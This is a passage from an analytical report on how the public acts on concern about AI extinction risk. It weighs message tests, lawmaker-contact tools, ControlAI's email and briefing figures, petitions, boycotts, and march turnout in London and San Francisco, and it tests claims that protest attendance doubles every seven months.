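The researchers did not record whether anyone took action. Their method ranks messages against one another, and even people who would never sign anything have to choose a favourite, so the top message might move half the public to act or almost nobody. The team's focus groups give some reason to doubt that concern about jobs would lead people to act. Participants cared deeply about the subject but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

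Three messages are also too few to represent a theme well. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though probably not high enough to overtake jobs.

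Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that these ideas come from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly on AI.

Nuclear weapons don't fit this theory well. A nuclear war could also have killed everyone, and fear of one helped bring crowds of protesters to The Hague in 1983. In a footnote on *The Day After*, an American television film about nuclear war, the researchers argue that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, the problem with AI extinction is that people can't picture it, and a campaign might be able to change that. Messages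 about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, and they scored higher than messages about existential risk, which fits this explanation.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, ran a British trial with 3,467 adults that included a real petition. Participants read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. A tech founder describes the results in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the most effective harm, so the 14 probably does not mean that 14 per cent would act.

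By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, about nine times the rate in Battiston and colleagues' study. The petition may have been easier to reach, or people may have cared more about AI by 2026. The most important question here is whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about the environment, but the essay gives only the overall share.

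Extinction ranked last among the themes in both the American and British tests. Jobs ranked first in the American test, which did not include the environment, but well behind the environment in the British one, so the top theme evidently depends on which others are tested.

According to the essay, anger was the only emotion in the British trial that predicted action. Social Change Lab, in an analysis for Waging Nonviolence (2025), had already called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement. But of the three petitions Battiston and colleagues tested, the balanced one aroused the least anger and fear, and it received 52 per cent of the real signatures. Anger may matter more for joining a protest than for signing a moderate petition.

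The essay needs some care as a source. According to the essay, Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on Seismic's survey and others, describe that concern as steady at around 60 per cent. The essay also contrasts PauseAI's largest march, of about 300 people, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered 1,800 signatures against a data centre. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the message, because signing a petition is much easier than marching.

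### The case for keeping extinction in the message

Campaigners who lead with extinction do not appear to have published a direct reply to these tests. Some evidence supports their approach, though, including some from their critics.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently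 disempower it if development went largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60 per cent bracket to the 60–80 per cent bracket.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore talk of their own death. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it. But everyone had chosen to attend an event about that book, there was no comparison group, and they answered right after hearing one of the book's authors. The survey also didn't cover what anyone did afterwards. The event lasted an hour, while the messages in the American test were about a line long. A campaign can hold hour-long events for a few hundred people at a time, but it needs much shorter messages to reach millions.

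The message tests also measure how the average person responds, but a small movement may need people who are not average. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, and they regard its members as unusual in this respect. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, a message about jobs might bring in 3,000 signatures and no volunteers, while one about extinction might bring in 500 signatures and ten volunteers. The jobs message would get six times as many signatures, but a group trying to found a local chapter would choose the extinction message. Neither the American nor the British test appears to have counted volunteers.

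Lawmakers may also respond differently from the public. The LessWrong essay argues against leading with extinction in public, but it credits ControlAI with using extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. A lobbyist in a meeting has time to make the argument and answer objections, as Soares did at Harvard.

The hardest question for those who would mobilise people over everyday harms is what those people would then demand. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophe, but they concede that it could lead only to age limits. A worker afraid of losing their job might be content with retraining or better unemployment benefits, neither of which would slow the development of superintelligence.

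Campaigns may not have to choose one message, and PauseAI has campaigned on jobs. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

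## Emails to lawmakers, petitions and boycotts

ControlAI's *How to Help* lists writing to their senators through an automated form as the main action for individual Americans. Several other groups offer similar forms, and much of what we know about public action on AI risk comes from counting the messages and signatures people send through them.

### How a contact tool works

People often hear about AI risk from a video or an advert. ControlAI (2026) reports that between December 2024 and January 2026 it worked on 14 videos with online creators who together had more than 20 million subscribers. Viewers who want to act can then go to a web form.

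Users enter their details on the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* page, and the software looks up their representative and two senators and drafts a message that users can edit before sending. It also forwards any replies to the user. On the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* page, users also choose the issues that matter most to them, and the draft changes to match. ControlAI's British form produces an email asking the user's MP to sign its campaign statement. Using the form takes less than a minute, according to ControlAI's *Take Action*.

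Once someone sends a message through a campaign, the campaign has their email address and can ask them to do more. The Center for AI Safety promises updates on how to stay involved. ControlAI invites people to join a local chapter and offers a call with its staff to anyone who has contacted more than five officials. Commitment rises in the same stages that *Micromobilization* describes, but the first step is much easier.

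PauseAI's older email builder had users pick each section of the letter from a menu, fill in the names by hand and send it themselves. PauseAI also advised them to add something about why they cared. In 2026 it introduced Activoice, which sends a personalised email in under a minute. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* has a short phone script, supplied by ControlAI, for asking members of Congress to back a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut their models down.

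Making it easier to contact lawmakers removes only some of the obstacles. In *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025) asked 1,001 American adults about contacting Congress. Of those who had not done so in the past year, 37 per cent said it was too difficult and 22 per cent said it took too much time. A one-minute form addresses both complaints. But 41 per cent said members of Congress don't care about people like them. A quicker form won't change that belief, and an automatic reply could well reinforce it.

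### Thirty thousand senders

ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to contact lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. They sent more than 160,000 messages about the risk of extinction from superintelligence, or about five each. An American has two senators and a representative, so one use of a form can send two or three messages, and many senders may have used it only once or twice. By June 2026 ControlAI put the total at more than 195,000 messages.

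ControlAI's mailing list had more than 200,000 people on it in May 2026, about a quarter of them British and the rest American, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Their figures on the campaign come from ControlAI itself, so they are not an independent check. Both writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI was able to comment on their draft.

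We can express the 30,000 senders as a share of three groups. To estimate the number of concerned adults, we use a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI could one day destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. We assume that Britons worry as much as Americans.

| Group | Approximate size | Share who sent a message through ControlAI |
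|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's mailing list | 200,000 | 15% |
| Adults in both countries who think AI could destroy humanity | 200 million | 0.015%, or one in 6,700 |
| All adults in both countries | 320 million | 0.009%, or one in 11,000 |

The 15 per cent figure is rough. ControlAI counted the senders up to January 2026, but the figure for the list dates from May, when the list had probably grown. Some senders may never have joined the list, and others may have joined it by sending a message, so the list may partly consist of people who had already acted. ControlAI has not said how many subscribers it asked to write, or how often. Both numbers are rounded, and nobody outside the organisation has checked them.

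The two lower rates are more robust, because even a large error in the 30,000 would leave them tiny. But they count only people who used one organisation's tools. People also wrote through the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI, or on their own. By September 2026 the environmental group Food & Water Watch was asking its supporters to write to Congress about superintelligence. The number of people who have written to a lawmaker about AI risk is therefore higher than 30,000, and it could be several times higher without changing the general picture.

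Many Americans contact Congress. About 22 per cent of the people Moses and colleagues surveyed said they had contacted a member of Congress in the past year, and about a fifth of those had used an advocacy website or app. That comes to 4 per cent of adults, or roughly 11 million Americans. People overstate such activity in surveys, and other estimates of the share who contact Congress run from 8 to 15 per cent. But even at 8 per cent, if a fifth used such tools, that would be about four million people. Most people who write to Congress this way have evidently not done so through ControlAI.

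The British subscribers have been less active than the Americans. They make up a quarter of the list but had sent only about 6 per cent of the messages by May 2026, or just over 10,000 emails. Part of the difference is that a Briton has only one MP to write to. But even if every American use of the form produced three messages, Americans would have used it about once for every three subscribers, compared with once for every five in Britain.

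### Ten thousand emails against 160 meetings

The British campaign is the only one where we can compare the number of emails with a result. ControlAI asks politicians to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should bring in binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza attributes about 5 to 10 of those signatures to the 10,000 emails from subscribers, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

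ControlAI's own staff got far more signatures per contact. They held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and about 48.5 per cent of those who had not already backed the campaign signed after a briefing.

Emails compare better with briefings when both are measured in hours of work. At a minute each, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take the public 17 to 33 hours. About three staff worked on the British briefings for 16 months, or about 48 months of full-time work in total. If the 160 meetings were all with different, uncommitted politicians, they produced about 78 signatures, each taking roughly 100 hours of staff time. The campaign also doesn't have to pay volunteers for their time. These figures leave out what ControlAI spent on videos, adverts and software to find people willing to write, which may have been a lot. Even so, the emails were probably not as wasteful as the ratio of 2,000 to one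 suggests.

Politicians who agree to a meeting are also easier to persuade than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI approached every British lawmaker, about 1,400 people by lgonza's figures, and roughly one in nine took a meeting. It would therefore be a mistake to tell a donor that half of all politicians will sign if briefed, just as it would be to apply a mailing list's action rate to the whole public.

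By the same calculation, about 47 people signed without a briefing. Subscribers' emails account for 5 to 10 of them, and the rest may have answered an email from ControlAI's staff or followed a colleague. It is also unclear how the estimate of 5 to 10 was reached. It is easy to credit the email when an MP signs in reply to a constituent, but if an MP accepts a briefing because three constituents have written, and then signs, the signature would be counted as a result of the briefing. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, a campaign page from August 2026, credits the thousands of messages "in part" for the lawmakers' support, which is a looser claim and harder to test.

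Most of the emails came in the second half of 2025 or later, and lgonza concludes that they do not explain most of the signatures. So politicians will sign a statement without much pressure from voters. It is less clear whether they will spend political capital on a law, and PauseAI's leaders think they won't.

da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, imagine a member of the European Parliament who believes everything in an excellent briefing and then does nothing, because no voter has ever mentioned the subject to her. They say they met something close to this in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. If they are right, emails and briefings do different jobs, and counting signatures on a statement measures only what briefings are good at. But da Rui and Fournes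 were raising money for a movement when they wrote this, and one MEP's remark is thin evidence. Politicians who don't want to act can always say that they are waiting for the public.

### What an office does with the mail

Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That total includes requests for tours and for help with government agencies, so it isn't a count of political opinions. The endnote for the figure in Noveck's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* describes New Jersey's call centres and gives no source for the number. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2016 Congressional Research Service report that put electronic messages alone at hundreds of millions a year.

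ControlAI's share is very small even against the lower total of 81 million. Its 160,000 messages over 14 months come to about 137,000 a year. If all of them had gone to Congress, they would have made up 0.17 per cent of that total, an average of about five a week for each of the 535 members. A House office can get around 1,600 calls, emails and letters a week on policy alone.

According to LegBranch's *Managing constituent correspondence*, software in lawmakers' offices logs incoming emails automatically, and 95 per cent of the offices in one sample kept a record of every letter and email. A template email is therefore probably counted, even if nobody reads beyond the first line.

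Personal messages seem to influence lawmakers more than templates do. In a survey of congressional staff, about 70 per cent of offices indicated that fewer than 50 personalised messages could be enough to sway an undecided member. Staff may overstate the public's influence, since few would admit to ignoring constituents. Two experiments in state legislatures provide firmer evidence. Researchers randomly chose which members would receive messages about a bill, and the messages raised a legislator's chance of voting the way the senders wanted by 12 per cent in one study and 20 per cent in the other. However, state legislators get much less mail than members of Congress, and neither finding comes from a campaign about AI.

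A form letter can make it obvious that the sender did not write it. The letter in Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* misspells the AI company Anthropic's name twice, so staff could easily recognise unedited copies. It also includes complaints about data centres harming communities and the environment, so an office that sorts its mail by subject might file it under data centres. ControlAI does not support policies such as data-centre moratoriums, because they do not address the risk of extinction.

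Da Rui and Fournes argue that the number of emails matters more than how well they are written. In their view, representatives look at how many people took the trouble to write and might remember the issue at the next election, while expert briefers supply the arguments. They have a fair point about style, but the argument depends on writing taking some effort. The easier a tool makes it to write, the less an email shows about its sender, and PauseAI advertises that Activoice takes under a minute. A campaign might do better to ask 50 people in one undecided member's district for a paragraph in their own words than to collect 5,000 template emails from across the country.

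Events can also move lawmakers faster than constituents' messages do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Within days, dozens of members of both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the article, said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. It is unclear from this how much earlier emails and briefings contributed, but the previous 14 months of constituents' messages had little visible effect on Congress, which is a reason to doubt that they led to the new bills.

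### Petitions and open statements

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, has the most signatures of any petition or statement on AI risk, with more than 136,000 by 2026. People anywhere in the world could sign, so there is no natural population to compare that number with. If all the signers had been American, they would have made up about one in 2,000 American adults. The statement got attention at least as much for who signed it as for how many did. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti names two signers who agree on little else, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

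PauseAI's counts are smaller and vaguer. Twelve chapters took part in its first campaign coordinated across countries, which was timed for the AI summit in India in February 2026. According to da Rui and Fournes, the campaign produced "thousands" of emails to representatives in 14 countries and "thousands" of petition signatures. In a later campaign about jobs, the French chapter sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 or more emails. PauseAI has also collected signatures from small groups of prominent people, including 60 policymakers on an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind and 152 professors on a German statement. Signatures like these, or those on the letter that nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed in 2026, carry weight because of what the signers know or do, but they don't measure public feeling.

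Some petitions have had almost no organisation behind them. Resistbot lets people sign letters to Congress by text message and displays the number of signers itself, so the counts don't come from campaigns. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a petition for the bill that a Resistbot user wrote on 10 September, had 645 signers by the middle of the month. Another Resistbot petition from the same day, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, had 233. A third, *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, started on 30 September and had 135 by early October.

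These numbers look very small beside a poll from the same weeks. The research firm Data for Progress found that 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But hardly any of those voters can have heard of a petition that one stranger had posted. In terms of the four steps, R was close to zero, so the 645 signatures are very weak evidence of how many people would have signed if asked. They do show that a week of alarming headlines doesn't by itself lead people to find and sign a petition.

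### What a signature shows about later action

Signing a petition takes about a minute and only requires agreeing with a sentence, but it usually lets the campaign contact the signer again. A signature means more than an answer to a pollster, since only one in fifteen of the people who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign did so. Still, we can't tell from a signature how the person ranks AI against the cost of living, or whether they will open the campaign's next email.

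People who sign petitions are surely more likely than others to write, march or give money later, because people who care more are more likely to sign. This doesn't show that signing makes people more active, and some may feel they have done their part. To measure the effect of signing, a campaign could offer a petition to a random half of its new subscribers, then send everyone the same request a month later and compare the two groups' responses. ControlAI and PauseAI have the means to run such a test, but neither appears to have published one, or even the share of signers who go on to do something else. PauseAI could not count participants until its first Activoice campaign.

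The evidence on what politicians do after signing is slightly better. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, so at most about a quarter of them had also signed the amendment. Perhaps nobody asked the others, and some may have disliked the details. The statement commits signatories only to binding regulation, well short of the worldwide ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

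### Boycotts

Boycotters are harder to count than petition signers because they take part by not buying something. Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription over AI risk looks the same in OpenAI's accounts as someone who has switched to a cheaper rival. Organisers can count pledges to cancel, but people who pledge may not follow through, and some may never have been paying customers.

An independent count would need a survey asking the general public whether they had stopped using a product, when, and why. Payment records or app downloads could show that customers left during a boycott, but not why. People can boycott an AI company over military contracts, copyright or its chief executive's politics without being worried about superintelligence.

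## Marches and riskier protest

Observers can count marchers but not boycotters, though one count can be double another for the same march. The highest count for any one protest about AI is 500 people.

### From three hecklers to a few hundred marchers

The protests began very small. Future Humanism, a website and a weak source, begins its account of their growth with three hecklers in May 2023. That October, PauseAI and its allies announced protests in seven places in six countries, including London, San Francisco and Melbourne, in the forum post *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. PauseAI's thirteen-country protest in May 2024 drew only about 20 people in London, the activist Michaël Trazzi estimated in a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), a post by Miller, the director of PauseAI's British chapter. StopAI's protests were no bigger. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article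 in Protagon based on reporting by The Times, describes StopAI supporters standing outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in July 2025 in matching red T-shirts, one dressed as a robot.

The first march to draw hundreds took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, then discussed their fears about AI in small groups at an "assembly" (Transformer, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). According to a PauseAI press release (2026), the official demand was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause.

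Trazzi, a former AI researcher, founded Stop the AI Race, which has been the main organiser in San Francisco. It wants the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). It first marched in March 2026, and in July it marched with a wider coalition. Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco* lists PauseAI and StopAI among the coalition's members. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* also covers the July march, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle.

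Protesters returned on 17 September, rallying outside Dreamforce, a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă* describes a march that day from OpenAI to City Hall, where protesters urged the mayor to declare a local AI emergency.

Stop the AI Race held its next protest on 14 November in about twenty cities. The marchers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following week, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. A week later, PauseAI UK marched through central London to Downing Street. A News and Yeni Şafak both covered the march.

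| Date | Place | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | An early protest | About 3 | Future Humanism |
| May 2024 | London | About 20 | Trazzi, commenting on Miller |
| June 2025 | London | "A few dozen"; about 75 | Transformer; Trazzi, commenting on Miller |
| July 2025 | San Francisco | About 25 | Protagon, from The Times |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
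| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, quoted by Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200; about 350; about 400 | Hindustan Times; Rote Fahne News; Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen; "dozens" | Torrez; Mediafax |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | La Nación, from the news agency AFP |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | About 100 | The organiser, quoted by La Nación |
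| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | A News; Yeni Şafak |

The two London figures for February can both be right. A count at the peak misses people who leave early or arrive late, while Pull the Plug's total includes everyone who came to the march or the assembly. Miller later said the crowd was too big for anyone to see all of it at once, so even the 300 is a rough estimate. The three figures for July in San Francisco are harder to reconcile, and the highest is nearly double the lowest.

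No single march since February has clearly been larger than London's. The November rallies may have drawn more people in total, but La Nación gives numbers for only two of the twenty or so cities. Even if 500 people did march in London, that is about one British adult in 110,000, compared with one person in 25 in the Dutch survey who had marched against the missiles.

Some marchers also came for other reasons. Before July's protest, Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from other groups, such as opponents of data centres. By that estimate, a crowd of 400 would include about 200 people from AI safety circles.

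### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller writes that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled roughly every seven months since the group began. He thinks it should keep growing because the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI varies along a bell curve, and more of them will see enough as AI improves. In his view, PauseAI can therefore leave much of the persuading to the AI companies and concentrate on organising people who are already worried.

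Trazzi questioned the figures in his comment. Turnout was flat between November 2023 and May 2024, dipped in February 2025, and reached about 75 that June. The claim therefore depends heavily on the 300 people of February 2026. But Miller's post says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were there in equal numbers, so only about 150 had come with PauseAI. Trazzi put the number of people calling for a pause at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which doesn't look like steady doubling. (That series is rough, and leaves out his own figure of 75.)

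The choice between 300 and 150 makes a large difference. Attendance that rises from 20 to 300 in the 27 months from November 2023 to February 2026 has a doubling time of

27 ÷ log₂(300 ÷ 20) ≈ 6.9 months

which is Miller's figure almost exactly. With 150 in place of 300, the doubling time is 9.3 months. Either number comes from only two points, and a different starting date would change it again.

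Sign-ups are better evidence for Miller's claim, because Pull the Plug had its own sign-up page. More than 100 people registered with PauseAI for the June 2025 protest and 227 for the February march, so registrations roughly doubled in eight months. If three-quarters of the 227 came, the same share as in June, PauseAI had about 170 marchers.

In his reply, Miller accepted most of the criticism. He said he had used the seven-month figure to show that the protests were growing at an increasing rate, and had not meant it to be precise. He thought 150 was somewhat too low, because many people had come for both groups. He said turnout was low in February 2025 because he was busy and put far less work into organising, which always affects attendance.

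If turnout follows organisers' effort, the theory that AI progress drives the growth is weaker, because the rise from 20 people to 150 may mostly reflect Miller's decision to spend most of his time on PauseAI UK from early 2025, and the help of organisers who joined later. Organisers can't double their hours every seven months for long, so to keep up that growth they would need more staff or volunteers, or a way to bring in more people per hour of work.

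The march of 21 November 2026 should have been a good test. It took place about 8.8 months after the February one, so the claimed rate predicts

turnout in November = turnout in February × 2^(8.8 ÷ 7) ≈ 2.4 × turnout in February

That comes to about 715 people if we start from February's peak of 300, or about 360 if we start from PauseAI's half of that crowd. Miller's target was at least 600, twice the size of the February march. The press reports of "hundreds" could mean 250 people or 800, so they are consistent with the prediction, the target or no growth. Both reports mention February's turnout of more than 300, but neither says that November's was higher. A headcount from a photograph or video of the whole march would show how many people took part.

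The San Francisco marches are clearer evidence, though a different group ran them and Miller made no claim about them. If attendance had doubled every seven months from nearly 200 in March, about 430 people would have marched there on 14 November. About 150 did, fewer than in March or July. Holding rallies in twenty cities at once explains little of the drop, since people in Paris or Berlin would not have travelled to California. AI had also advanced since March, and there was far more alarming news about it, which should have increased attendance according to Miller's theory.

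September's protest is even harder to reconcile with the theory. It came just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI had recently disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour by its models. Yet only dozens of people came. Trazzi had called it a "rapid-response" march, and it took place on a weekday morning. The alarming news evidently didn't make up for the few days' notice and the clash with work.

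Miller's most ambitious scenario has a million people marching in Westminster after a serious AI accident that humanity survives. At the claimed doubling rate, a crowd of 300 would not reach a million until the end of 2032. Trazzi calculated that it would reach about 10,000 by February 2029, when some forecasters expect AI to outperform top human experts, so the accident would have to increase the crowd a hundredfold. He gave the doubling a 50 per cent chance of continuing, the accident a 10 per cent chance of happening and the government a 10 per cent chance of acting on the protest, which gives an overall chance of 0.5 per cent.

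Miller objected that an accident and government action are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after an accident. He put the chance of an accident at 30 per cent but gave no figure for the chance that a government would then act. If that were 50 per cent, the scenario's chance would be 7.5 per cent, fifteen times Trazzi's estimate. Neither man had data for any of these numbers.

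### The march that needs 100,000 people

Attendance can keep doubling each year only if each year's crowd reliably draws the next. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which small differences between people can determine whether a crowd grows very quickly or not at all. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before they will join. Someone willing to march alone has a threshold of zero, and someone who wants the safety or sense of purpose of a large crowd might have a threshold of 5,000.

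If ten people will each join a march only once a certain number of others are marching, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9, all ten end up marching. The first person starts alone, the second joins, those two are enough for the third, and so on. But if the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, nobody would join the first. Turnout would fall from ten to one, even though the two groups hold almost identical views and a survey could hardly tell them apart.

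The model is very simple, and in this form it assumes that a stranger in the crowd influences people as much as a friend does. But it gives a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a march of 300. Those 300 might be nearly everyone in the city who would ever march over AI, or thousands more might join if the crowd reached 1,000.

*March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks visitors to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The threshold is there because, according to the page, large marches can be powerful but small ones "can send the wrong message". Once enough people have pledged, the organisers will set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. Otherwise they will not hold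 the march and will put their efforts into something else.

The pledge would rescue the second group of ten. Suppose each of them could promise to march only if all ten did. Everyone's threshold is nine or lower, so everyone could safely sign, and the missing person with a threshold of 1 would no longer matter. For an ordinary march to grow to 100,000, there must be enough people willing to join at every size along the way. The pledge only needs 100,000 people who would march in a crowd that big. (Stop the AI Race asks AI companies for the same kind of promise, since none of them wants to be the only one to pause.)

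By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 per cent of the target, and another 1,896 had asked to hear about marches. Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute was still promoting the pledge in August on its list of ways to help.

Raemon, the LessWrong user who designed the page, had hoped that early pledges would attract more. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, Raemon's post asking people to sign, gave a count of 711 and set a first goal of 1,000, the point at which visitors might start to believe the march could happen. Pledging takes almost no effort, but people may not bother until enough others have signed. The post dates from February 2026 at the latest, so the count grew by at most about 115 a month up to the end of May. At that rate it would take another 70 years to reach 100,000.

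However, the count is weak evidence of how many people would march if asked. Raemon wrote that the institute had not decided whether to promote the march heavily and was only inviting people who would obviously want to come. Reaching 100,000 would mean asking millions of people who have never heard of the book.

If 100,000 people pledged to march, fewer than 100,000 would come. People have to sign before they know the date, and one reader replied that even with 30 days' notice they would be free on fewer than half of all days. If people followed through at the same rate as those who signed up for PauseAI's June 2025 protest, about 75,000 would come. The number would be below 7,000 if they followed through at the rate of people who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition.

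Several readers wanted a lower target, such as 10,000. One argued that a march of that size would get into the news and make the next one bigger. This reader cited Moscow in 2011, where people came to the second big rally against electoral fraud after seeing that the first had been safe. Raemon pointed out that the first Moscow rally already had at least 50,000 people. In Raemon's view, a march of 10,000 would take nearly as much work as one of 100,000, and famous supporters would help only once. Raemon also thought people were tired of political demands and would agree more readily to one big march than to a series. Another reader would fly to Washington to join 100,000 people but probably not 10,000, which fits the threshold model.

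Stop the AI Race and PauseAI UK have taken the opposite approach, holding a series of small marches. Repeated marches give organisers practice and a list of people to invite next time, and they don't require 100,000 people to agree in advance. The falling turnout in San Francisco is consistent with Raemon's worry about exhaustion, but also with several other explanations, and nobody has yet tried the single big march.

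### Hunger strikes, blockades and arrests

According to Financial Express, Trazzi first attracted attention in 2025 with a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand a freeze on AI development. In Granovetter's terms, a hunger striker has a threshold close to zero, meaning they will protest even if almost nobody else does. Such people are rare, but one can get into the news without a crowd. Trazzi went on to organise marches, which other people could join with much less sacrifice.

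Blockades have also involved only a few people. Before a February 2025 protest at OpenAI's San Francisco office, StopAI said at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. Police arrested three people for trespassing after they allegedly refused to leave the company's property, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. StopAI was demanding that OpenAI shut down and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

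StopAI has also joined lawful protests. It was part of the coalition behind the July 2026 march. Police closed streets for the marchers, and Rote Fahne News reports no confrontations, unlike at earlier protests outside OpenAI. The march drew at least eight times as many people as StopAI's own protest a year earlier. This may be due more to the size of the coalition than to the lower risk, but two events aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

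Police detained several people at a demonstration of about 30 outside Nasdaq's headquarters in New York on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. These detentions are a poor measure of how many people will take risks over AI safety, because the protest was also about other issues. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* quotes banners against "tech oligarchs" and the immigration agency ICE, and lists surveillance cameras and the environment among the protesters' concerns. About three dozen people from two groups gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office the same day. A speaker from one of the groups, Ban RSI, called for a global ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

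Trespass and fasting are nonviolent, and the main protest groups have tried to keep them distinct from violence. PauseAI bars even trespass. The alleged threats against OpenAI's staff in November 2025 were far more serious, though they were not attacks. Miller describes PauseAI UK's commitment to non-violence as "absolute" and links it to the group's measured tone, which is meant to appeal to people who have never been politically active. One violent act by someone loosely connected to the movement could put off many of these people, and organisers cannot vet everyone who joins a public march.

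## Who the active members are, and how much of the work they do

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, estimated in 2026 that about 20 volunteers in his chapter spent more than three hours a month, not counting time at events, on behind-the-scenes work such as finding speakers, planning march routes and emailing people who might come. He thought perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably come to an event or join another activity when asked.

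### The core of PauseAI UK

The table compares Miller's two groups with the 300 people at the February 2026 march, half of whom came with Pull the Plug. It assumes that everyone in both groups attended.

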